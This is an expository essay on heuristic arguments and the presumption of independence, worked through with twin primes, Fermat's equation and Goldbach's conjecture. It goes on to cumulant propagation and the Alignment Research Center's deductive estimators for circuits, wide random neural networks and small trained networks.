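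An optimal estimator runs in polynomial time, and no other polynomial-time program does noticeably better on average. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, by contrast, has to be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. The average squared difference between any two optimal estimators for the same problem is also small, whereas two logical inductors can disagree permanently about an independent sentence.

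Optimal estimators can sometimes give answers about impossible situations. An estimator for f(x) given that x has some property M also produces a number when x lacks M. Kosoy shows that these numbers are also nearly unique if it is hard enough to tell that x lacks M. The theorem about conditioning for logical inductors guarantees nothing once the condition can be disproved.

Neither theory determines the right probability for a single number, such as the licence plate 7614829. Any program can have finitely many answers written into it, so an estimator could give any probability for 7614829 and still be optimal. The estimate also depends on the distribution the number is drawn from. If the number came from someone who makes puzzles by multiplying two primes, the right estimate would be close to zero.

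## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Number theorists often estimate the answer to a single question, such as how many twin primes there are below a million, without a proof or a random sample. They calculate what they can and treat two properties as independent if they know of no connection between them. The mathematician Terence Tao stated this practice as a rule in 2012. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how to make this kind of reasoning precise, much as logicians made the notion of proof precise.

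### Twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same holds for the number two places further on. Calculating how often both are prime is extraordinarily difficult. The *presumption of independence* supplies a default. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate

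$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B),$$

and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. Here this gives a probability of 1/(ln N)², and so about

$$\frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}$$

twin prime pairs below N. This number grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat different pairs as independent of one another, the probability that there are infinitely many, as the twin prime conjecture states, is 1.

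Some connections between x and x + 2 are easy to find. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time. Independence would make both odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate doubles. A third of the time, neither number is a multiple of 3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so this correction lowers the estimate to 3/4 of its value. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together, all these factors multiply the original estimate by about 1.32.

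These corrections follow a second rule of Tao's. When two events have an obvious connection and nobody suspects another, one treats them as independent after accounting for that connection. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) reports that the number of twin primes closely matches such predictions as far as anyone has counted.

The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet for pairs x and x + 1, the same method again gives a first estimate of N/(ln N)² and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. In the calculation above, the factor for 2 becomes 0 instead of 2, so the corrected estimate is 0.

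### Chance and defeasibility

The corrected estimate is about 1.6 pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If such pairs occurred at random at the estimated rate, a stretch of this length would contain four or more roughly 7 percent of the time, so the surplus is no reason to look for a mistake. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty *chance*, and the method itself quantifies it.

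They distinguish it from *defeasibility*, the possibility that a further argument will overturn the estimate. The probability of 1 for infinitely many neighbouring primes did not account for this possibility, and neither does the probability of 1 for the twin prime conjecture. A betting price has to reflect both kinds of uncertainty, so someone who has just worked out the twin prime estimate should not pay a full dollar for a ticket on the conjecture.

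### Fermat's equation with exponent 4

Fermat's last theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers if $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is long and difficult, but a standard heuristic argument takes only a few lines. Christiano and colleagues work through the argument to show how an estimate changes as people notice more.

Take n = 4, and let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left. The sum then lies between $a^4$ and $2a^4$, a range of $a^4$ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form $a^4 + b^4$ with b no larger than a, and about 0.189a of them, rounded down, are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of values with both is

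$$a^4 \times \frac{a}{a^4} \times \frac{\lfloor 0.189a \rfloor}{a^4} = \frac{\lfloor 0.189a \rfloor}{a^3}.$$

For a up to 5, the range contains no fourth powers. For a = 6 it contains one, so the chance of a solution is 1/216, or about 0.5 percent. Treating the different values of a as independent gives a total chance of 2.8 percent for exponent 4. The total is 0.14 percent for exponent 5 and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents together.

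The intermediate figures are averages over the places where the two kinds of numbers might fall, not actual frequencies. For a = 6, the range has 1,296 numbers, so the true share with both properties is either zero or at least 1 in 1,296, whereas the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about 1 in 280,000.

Someone can now check a = 6 directly. The only fourth power in the range is $7^4 = 2401$. Subtracting $6^4 = 1296$ leaves 1105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between $5^4 = 625$ and $6^4$. Ruling out this case lowers the total from 2.8 to 2.3 percent.

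The different values of a are also connected, because if a and b share a factor in a solution, dividing all three numbers by it gives a smaller solution. Once the smaller values of a are excluded, only values of b that share no factor with a can produce a solution. On average, about 61 percent of values qualify, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent.

Fourth powers and sums of the form $a^4 + b^4$ are both more common near the bottom of the range, so they coincide more often than evenly spread numbers would. This raises the estimate by about 18 percent, to 1.7 percent.

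Remainders also affect the estimate. A fourth power always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. If a is not a multiple of 5, then $a^4 + b^4$ leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and a match is somewhat less likely because no fourth power leaves 2. If a is a multiple of 5 and b is not, the sum always leaves 1, as does every fourth power that isn't a multiple of 5, so a match is four times as likely. The second case is rarer but has a larger effect, so the estimate rises by a third, to 2.2 percent. Other divisors similarly raise or lower the estimate.

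The figure ends up close to its starting value. Checking more small cases lowers it much further, because the chance of a solution shrinks rapidly as a grows. A modest number of checks gives 99.99 percent confidence that the equation has no solutions for exponent 4.

### Fermat's equation with exponent 3

For exponent 3, the chance of a solution for a given value of a shrinks only in proportion to 1/a. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so by the same argument a solution is practically certain to exist. There should be only about three solutions for values up to a million, and a search of that range finds none. With three expected, a search would find none about 5 percent of the time, so the result gives some reason for suspicion but is not conclusive.

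An algebraic identity reveals what is wrong. If $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, then also

$$(a^9 + 6a^6b^3 + 3a^3b^6 - b^9)^3 + (-a^9 + 3a^6b^3 + 6a^3b^6 + b^9)^3 = \bigl(3abc\,(a^6 + a^3b^3 + b^6)\bigr)^3.$$

One solution therefore leads to an endless series of larger ones. The estimate had treated solutions of different sizes as unrelated, but closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one by this identity. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

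Christiano and colleagues note that the identity is much easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that mathematicians knew it centuries earlier. But the identity alone only makes the independence assumption doubtful, and the step that lowers the estimate to 0 is already a proof for exponent 3. The example shows that an estimate of certainty can be wrong, but it gives less reason to hope that a quick heuristic argument would have corrected it.

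They regard the cubic case as unusual and contrast it with $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution is

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

### From proof verifiers to heuristic estimators

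In each of these arguments, every step is valid deduction except the presumption of independence. This makes it reasonable to hope that a program could check them. A *proof verifier* is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression X and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ and returns a best guess of the value of X, written

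$$\tilde{E}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m).$$

The estimator can estimate the probability of a statement by estimating a quantity X that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. It always returns a number, even before it has received any arguments. A verifier needs only one proof, because a proof settles the question, but an estimator has to combine a set of arguments, since any of them may undermine another.

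*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats such a program as still hypothetical but describes how it should behave in a simple case. Let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the individual digits, each should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Given proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

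The first proof moved the estimate away from 78. Christiano and colleagues (2022) therefore do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. They also do not expect the program to find arguments by itself, so its estimates can be only as good as the arguments people supply.

This resembles an interactive proof in which the person supplying arguments is the prover and the estimator is the verifier, but the guarantees are much weaker. Soundness limits a verifier's chance of accepting a false claim, whereas the estimator only has to meet general conditions on its estimates, such as those listed below. In return, one can hope for reasonable estimates from a prover with realistic computing power. The argument for the number of twin primes fits on a page, while the prover in an interactive proof may need to do exponential work.

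### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. If X is a constant written out as a number, the estimate is that number.
2. Estimates are linear, so $\tilde{E}(aX + bY) = a\tilde{E}(X) + b\tilde{E}(Y)$ for any constants a and b and the same arguments throughout.
3. The estimator respects proofs. One can convert a proof that X is at least 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
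4. An argument that is irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
5. Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then $\tilde{E}(XY) = \tilde{E}(X)\,\tilde{E}(Y)$.

The second and third properties together imply that if someone proves X and Y equal, there is an argument that makes the estimator give them equal estimates. The fourth and sixth are informal, because "irrelevant" and "no reason" have no exact definition here. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

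They give an example of a simple estimator that violates linearity. It accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far, so it never contradicts a proof. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The only provable bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each one the value 1/2. By linearity, its estimate for their sum should be 2, but it gives 1 because the sum is provably 1. With the presumption of independence, each product would have the value 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the four would add up to 1.

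The six properties may not be enough to make an estimator reasonable, so Christiano and colleagues also propose a test. They would collect informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing, along with the estimates these arguments support. Given a formal version of each argument, a candidate estimator should produce the corresponding estimate, and it should stay close to that estimate even when someone adds misleading arguments. Any argument that greatly changed the estimate for the number of twin primes would be a major discovery in number theory, so an estimator whose output changes that much has probably accepted a bad argument. The test would have to include examples that the estimator's designers hadn't seen, since they could write known answers into the program.

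Existing models of the primes don't meet this standard. Harald Cramér's 1936 model replaces the primes with a random set that contains each whole number x above 2 with probability 1/ln x. It needs corrections, since about half the numbers in such a set are even. But if any proved fact about the primes could serve as a correction, one could reach any conclusion by choosing the right facts. Number theorists use judgment to decide which corrections are appropriate, and nobody has yet formalized that judgment.

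### Deductive and inductive estimates

The definition of a heuristic estimator includes Monte Carlo estimates, in which each argument is just a calculated case. Christiano and colleagues want to set these apart but admit they can't define the difference formally.

Suppose we want to sum a program's outputs over $2^{256}$ inputs, and we estimate from a heuristic argument that the average output is 4.5. We then run the program on 1,000 random inputs and get 7 every time. A *deductive* estimator corrects only those 1,000 terms, which raises the estimated total by 2,500, a negligible amount. An *inductive* estimator also treats the remaining outputs as probably close to 7, which raises the estimate to about $7 \times 2^{256}$.

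The inductive estimate is almost certainly better here, but it depends on how the 1,000 inputs were chosen. Inputs picked because their output was 7 would not justify the conclusion about the other inputs. The deductive correction would still be right, because those terms are part of the sum either way.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to reasoning about causes and effects. A program's code determines general facts about it, and these facts determine its outputs. A deductive estimate also goes from the code to the outputs. A Monte Carlo estimate goes back from some outputs to the existence of an unknown general fact, then forward from that fact to predict the other outputs.

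The procedure could use the outputs of a fixed pseudorandom function instead of random inputs. It would then be deterministic and, if the function were good enough, just as accurate, but it would still infer a general fact from a few cases without identifying that fact.

The distinction matters to them because they want estimates that explain the result. Seeing a program answer yes on 1,000 random inputs is stronger evidence that it nearly always answers yes than a heuristic argument could be, since no overlooked connection can undermine the sample. But the sample doesn't show what in the program makes it answer yes, and it would be the same if someone had made the code unreadable without changing its outputs. A short proof that the program always answers yes would have to identify the relevant structure, and they think a heuristic argument can do this too, though without a proof's certainty.

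Being deductive isn't enough to make an argument a good explanation. One can prove that a program always answers yes by running it on every input, which explains very little. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by

$$\log_2 \tilde{E}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|,$$

where |π| is the length of the argument. Suppose the program has 1,024 possible inputs, and that without an explanation each answer seems as likely to be no as yes. The probability of all yeses is then $2^{-1024}$, for a score of −1,024. An exhaustive proof with one step per input raises the probability to 1, but its length brings the score back to −1,024. A proof in 50 steps would score −50. They doubt this exact formula, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others and length ignores this.

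Deductive estimates can also be practical when simulation is not. Imagine 15 frictionless billiard balls that start at random places on the left half of a table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. We want the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. An exact description needs 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. If we treat the balls as independent, we need only track the probability distribution over one ball's four numbers. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side, so the answer is very close to 50 percent. We could also get this answer by simulating the 15 balls, but we could not simulate $10^{20}$ gas molecules. The calculation for a single molecule would take no longer than the one for a single ball.

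This estimate is defeasible too. If all the balls start almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, and far enough apart, they never collide and stay on the left. This is extremely unlikely, but after a long time it accounts for most of the remaining tendency of the balls to be on the left. The calculation that assumes independence leaves this case out because it gives every pair of balls a fresh chance of colliding at each moment.

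### Why mathematicians believe what they can't prove

Mathematicians often describe conjectures as confirmed by evidence that falls short of proof, as Franklin (2020) observes in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*. In *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, Paseau (2023) questions the usual view that a claim without a proof is a mere conjecture that nobody may rely on. Gowers argues that mathematicians can't do without judgments based on evidence short of proof. To prove that P implies Q, they often look for an intermediate statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. If there are several candidates, they have to guess which are true before spending months on one of them.

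Much of this evidence is inductive. *Is it plausible*, a 2023 essay, describes "reasoning from consequence", in which we gain confidence in a claim because it implies things that turn out to be true. Gowers takes a more exact version from George Pólya. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of being true and implies B. If B has only a 1 percent chance of being true when A is false, then finding that B is true raises the probability of A to 99 percent. If B has a 90 percent chance of being true when A is false, the same finding raises the probability of A only to about 53 percent.

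Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. People have checked it up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. The philosopher Alan Baker argues that this alone should add little confidence, since almost all whole numbers are far larger. Gowers thinks this objection has force only if there is reason to suspect that the smaller numbers are unrepresentative, as there sometimes is in number theory, where some phenomena appear only for very large numbers. He is much more impressed by counts of how many ways each even number can be written as such a sum. Mathematicians predict these counts by treating the primes as random apart from their small divisors. For example, multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other numbers. Tables of the actual counts agree closely with the predictions. The predictions come from a deductive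 heuristic argument, and their success is inductive evidence that the argument hasn't missed anything important.

From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a heuristic argument convincing to themselves for more than 75 percent. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they have no formal standard to correct for their own bias. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

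Gowers offers an account of what "probably true" means for a statement whose truth is already fixed. His account relies on a *no-coincidence principle*: if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 7 stopped appearing in pi after some point, there would have to be a reason. Nobody has found a hint of one, and the 62.8 trillion digits computed by the time he wrote show no pattern. On this account, saying that pi almost certainly has no such bias means judging that there is almost certainly no reason for one. That judgment is based on how rarely similar reasons have turned up for similar numbers.

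He also gives an example in which this reasoning fails:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

Someone who knew only the formula $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ would give its value around a one in a trillion chance of being as close to a whole number as it is. Number theory explains the closeness by showing that the value is $640320^3 + 744$ plus extremely small terms.

Gowers's probabilities differ in kind from those of a heuristic argument because they account for the possibility of such hidden reasons. He gives the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90 percent chance of being true, though he stresses that he is not an expert on it. His remaining doubt is mainly about whether some strange and still unknown reason makes it false. The estimates for twin primes and Fermat's equation leave out this doubt about defeasibility.

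## Calculating heuristic estimates for circuits and neural networks

Christiano and colleagues know of no heuristic estimator with all six properties they ask for, so they suggest starting with a narrower task: estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 when every input bit is a fair coin flip. A *Boolean circuit* turns several input bits into one output bit through a fixed sequence of simple operations called gates. An "and" gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an "or" gate if at least one is, and an "exclusive or" gate, written XOR, if exactly one is. Running the circuit on every possible input would give the exact answer, but 100 input bits have about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many to check.

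### Treating every gate as independent

The simplest algorithm applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If the two inputs of a gate are 1 with probabilities p and q, the algorithm estimates that the output is 1 with probability pq for AND, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR, and p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q for XOR.

Christiano and colleagues try this on a circuit with three inputs, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. It outputs 1 only for the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, so the true probability is 2/8. The following gates fit the values they give:

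| Gate | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| a = $z_1$ XOR $z_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b = $z_1$ or $z_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| c = $z_2$ or $z_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| d = a and b | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| e = a and c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = d XOR e | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The algorithm makes its only mistake at the last gate, where it treats d and e as independent. Both depend on a, and both are 0 whenever a is 0. They are both 1 for 2/8 of the inputs, but under independence this would happen for only 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 of them. The difference is 7/64. XOR outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, so the error counts twice, once for d and once for e. Subtracting 14/64 from the estimate of 30/64 gives 16/64, the correct answer.

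Sharing an input doesn't always cause an error. Gates a and b both use $z_1$, but a also depends on $z_3$, so a is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of b. An argument about this circuit could therefore be very short, because it would only need to include the fact that d and e are related.

The same algorithm can handle circuits that are too large to check exhaustively, such as SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function with 256 output bits. If we treat the inputs of each operation as independent, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the output bits are independent too, a given input produces 256 zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. There are $2^{256}$ inputs of 256 bits, so the chance that at least one of them produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. According to Christiano and colleagues, an argument that changed this figure by even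 $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in cryptography.

### Cumulants

An estimator must track the connections between gates to correct for them. Christiano and colleagues explain their method with *arithmetic circuits*, which add and multiply ordinary numbers. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

For two quantities X and Y, the *covariance* is the part of the average product that independence leaves out:

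$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y].$$

For example, suppose a circuit computes $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$. The two factors have means 0 and 1, so assuming they are independent gives an estimate of 0 for the average of their product. But both factors contain $z_2$, and their covariance is the variance of $z_2$, which is 1. Adding this covariance to the estimate gives the correct average, 1.

Covariances don't capture every connection. Let X and Y be fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Z be their product. Knowing any one of the three gives no information about any other, so all the covariances are 0. But any two of them determine the third, and XYZ is always 1. The *third-order cumulant* κ(X,Y,Z) measures this three-way connection. It is whatever remains of the average product after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances:

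$$E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + \text{Cov}(X,Y)E[Z] + \text{Cov}(X,Z)E[Y] + \text{Cov}(Y,Z)E[X] + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

Here the cumulant is 1. In general, cumulants are defined so that we can find the average product of n quantities by dividing them into groups in every possible way, multiplying the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adding up the results. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance.

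If some of the quantities are independent of all the others, the cumulant of the whole set is 0. This suggests a broader presumption of independence, in which the estimator treats every cumulant as 0 until that cumulant is singled out in an argument. For quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution, all cumulants of order three and above are in fact 0.

*Cumulant propagation* works through a circuit gate by gate, calculating the cumulants of each new gate from those of earlier ones. Take a circuit that computes $u = z_1 z_2$, then $v = u z_1$, then $w = v z_2$. The output is $z_1^2 z_2^2$, whose average is 1. An estimator that tracks only means gives 0 at every gate. Tracking covariances doesn't help, because u has zero covariance with both $z_1$ and $z_2$. With third-order cumulants, the calculation goes as follows:

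1. At the first gate, $\kappa(u, z_1, z_2) = \text{Cov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{Cov}(z_2,z_2) = 1$. The other terms in the general formula are 0 because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, have mean 0 and follow a normal distribution.
2. At the second gate, $\text{Cov}(v, z_2) = \kappa(u, z_1, z_2) = 1$, because the remaining terms contain either the mean of $z_1$ or the covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and both are 0.
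3. At the third gate, the mean of w is $E[v]\,E[z_2] + \text{Cov}(v, z_2) = 0 + 1 = 1$.

A circuit with a million gates has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs of gates and more than $10^{17}$ triples, so the estimator can't track a cumulant for each one. In this system, an argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking. If several people supply arguments, the estimator combines their lists.

### Impossible probabilities

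Cumulant propagation can give answers that no probability could have. To apply it to a Boolean circuit, one rewrites the gates as arithmetic, as in the sum-check protocol. For example, let X be 1 when two random bits are both 1, let Y be 1 when only the first is, and let Z be 1 when only the second is. Each has probability 1/4, and no two of them can happen together. The covariance of each pair is therefore 0 − 1/16 = −1/16. Suppose that the argument lists everything needed to find these covariances but omits κ(X,Y,Z). The estimated probability that all three happen is then

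$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^3 + 3 \times \tfrac14 \times \left(-\tfrac1{16}\right) = \tfrac1{64} - \tfrac3{64} = -\tfrac1{32}.$$

The estimator therefore assigns a probability of about −3 percent to an impossible event and 103 percent to its negation. Including the missing cumulant, which is 1/32, would bring the first estimate to 0.

Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would be correct here but would violate linearity. The estimate for "X and Y" is 0. This event splits into "X, Y and Z", with an estimate of −1/32, and "X and Y but not Z", with an estimate of 1/32. If we raise only the negative estimate to 0, the two parts add up to 1/32 instead of 0. Christiano and colleagues also object that this repair discards all the information that went into the negative estimate.

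They trace the problem to squares, which can't be negative but can be given a negative average by cumulant propagation. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, cumulant propagation sets it to 0 and estimates the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ as −1.2. But X and Z must be correlated with each other, because both are so strongly correlated with Y. A better default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42.

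This default comes from choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known covariances. For pairs, the repair adds at most a polynomial amount of time. For connections among larger groups, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Cumulant propagation therefore has all their desired properties except respect for proofs, since its estimates can contradict the simple proof that a square is never negative.

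### When structure beats sampling

A Monte Carlo estimate of a probability can't be negative and needs no list of connections, but it can miss very rare events entirely.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how a program's structure can help in estimating its output. Suppose a program outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The program then outputs 1 with probability $10^{-18}$. Finding this by running the whole program on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million samples. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

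Knowing a circuit's structure can also help estimate the probability of common events. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49 percent of inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50 percent. If we know that only the first 10 bits affect the output, we can get the exact answer from 1,024 runs, one for each setting of those bits. With time for only 512 runs, an estimator could check half the settings and assign each of the rest a 50 percent chance of outputting 1. If the outputs look like coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

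The Alignment Research Center now judges deductive estimators by comparing them with random sampling. Given the time it takes to run a network N times, an estimator should have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that is about as long as the network's list of parameters. An explanation could meet this standard by just stating the answer, so the centre adds a second input to the network, called the context. The same explanation must then support accurate estimates for randomly chosen contexts, and there are usually too many contexts for it to list every answer. The centre also conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists.

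In an earlier study, from 2024, its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internal workings gave better estimates than plain sampling. But the most accurate methods used importance sampling, which still runs the model, on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, and then corrects for that choice. The team later moved to simpler networks, about which it could hope to prove results.

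In 2025, the Alignment Research Center announced deductive algorithms that compete with sampling on several randomly generated problems, though it had not yet published the details. One problem is to find the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of several other random directions. The algorithm adds the conditions one at a time and, after each one, replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, because it can calculate a polynomial's average exactly. The researchers extended the method to estimate how often random logical formulas are true when they are made of "or" clauses joined by "and".

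### Wide random networks

The most detailed results are about *multilayer perceptrons*, a simple kind of neural network that passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to each sum. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The *width* n is the number of sums, or neurons, in each layer.

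In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights, as networks have before training. Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

In the first layer, every weighted sum of normally distributed inputs is also normally distributed. If a sum has mean 0 and variance 1, its average after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. ReLU makes the distribution lopsided, so the sums in later layers are no longer exactly normal. The algorithm describes their distributions by their cumulants up to some order K. Updating the cumulants for a weighted sum is straightforward. For ReLU, the algorithm uses the first few terms of a polynomial series that approximates the function well for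 normally distributed inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as a form of the 2022 algorithm with new details that are essential for accuracy. One of these concerns the terms that the algorithm drops from the series. In a wide network, the covariance of two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the dropped terms contain higher powers of it, so they quickly become negligible as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink, so dropping the same terms there causes a lasting error. Wu and colleagues avoid this by separately calculating the averages of powers of each neuron's output. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. In a test on networks with four hidden layers, the error no longer fell with width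 when both corrections were removed.

With the corrections, the average squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ for wide networks, so doubling the width cuts it by a factor of eight if K is 3. In narrow networks, increasing K can make the estimate worse.

Wu and colleagues prove their main results for networks that use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and have a fixed number of layers. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an average squared error of order ε², and each run takes time proportional to n², for a total of n²/ε². Their basic algorithm matches this. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². For any fixed depth, this version is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

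They also tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the compact version's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sample points more evenly than chance would, reduced sampling's error by a factor of at most about 10.

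These comparisons count arithmetic operations and leave out repeated calculations that the current program still performs. Other small operations take up most of its running time. The factors are therefore evidence about the method, and a user running the existing code would not get the same speed-ups.

### Rare outputs of random networks

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the networks so that each output is 1 if a certain sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would take.

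With that many samples, an event of probability 1 in 570,000 would usually not appear, and if it appeared once, the estimate would be 100 times too high. The typical error of sampling is ten times the probability itself, so guessing 0 would be more accurate. For probabilities of about this size, the algorithm's error was below 30 percent. It kept beating all the methods it was compared with until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller.

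This supports the idea that structure helps most with rare events, at least when the structure is as simple as a wide random network's. Nobody has shown the same for the rare outputs of a large trained model.

The estimates can also guide training, because one can calculate how they change with the weights. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates of the smaller network's average error instead of samples. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the accuracy guarantees apply to random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

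### Very small trained networks

Training can create connections that low-order cumulants don't capture, so the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on every trained network, even among those with only two layers. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough that researchers can try to analyse them completely. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The task is to estimate how often a network's output is correct on sequences of random, normally distributed numbers.

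The smallest of the three networks that the centre describes in detail has 10 parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Its answer depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the input is in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in two thin wedges between the line $x_0 = x_1$ and the line where it switches its answer. Together, the wedges cover about one part in $2\pi \times 2048$ of the plane, so the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

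The centre also measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. One bit corresponds to a check that would succeed half the time by chance. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters accounts for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. The total is about 40 bits, which the centre thinks is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training had to do, so it considers the network fully understood.

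The researchers studied a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. They used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

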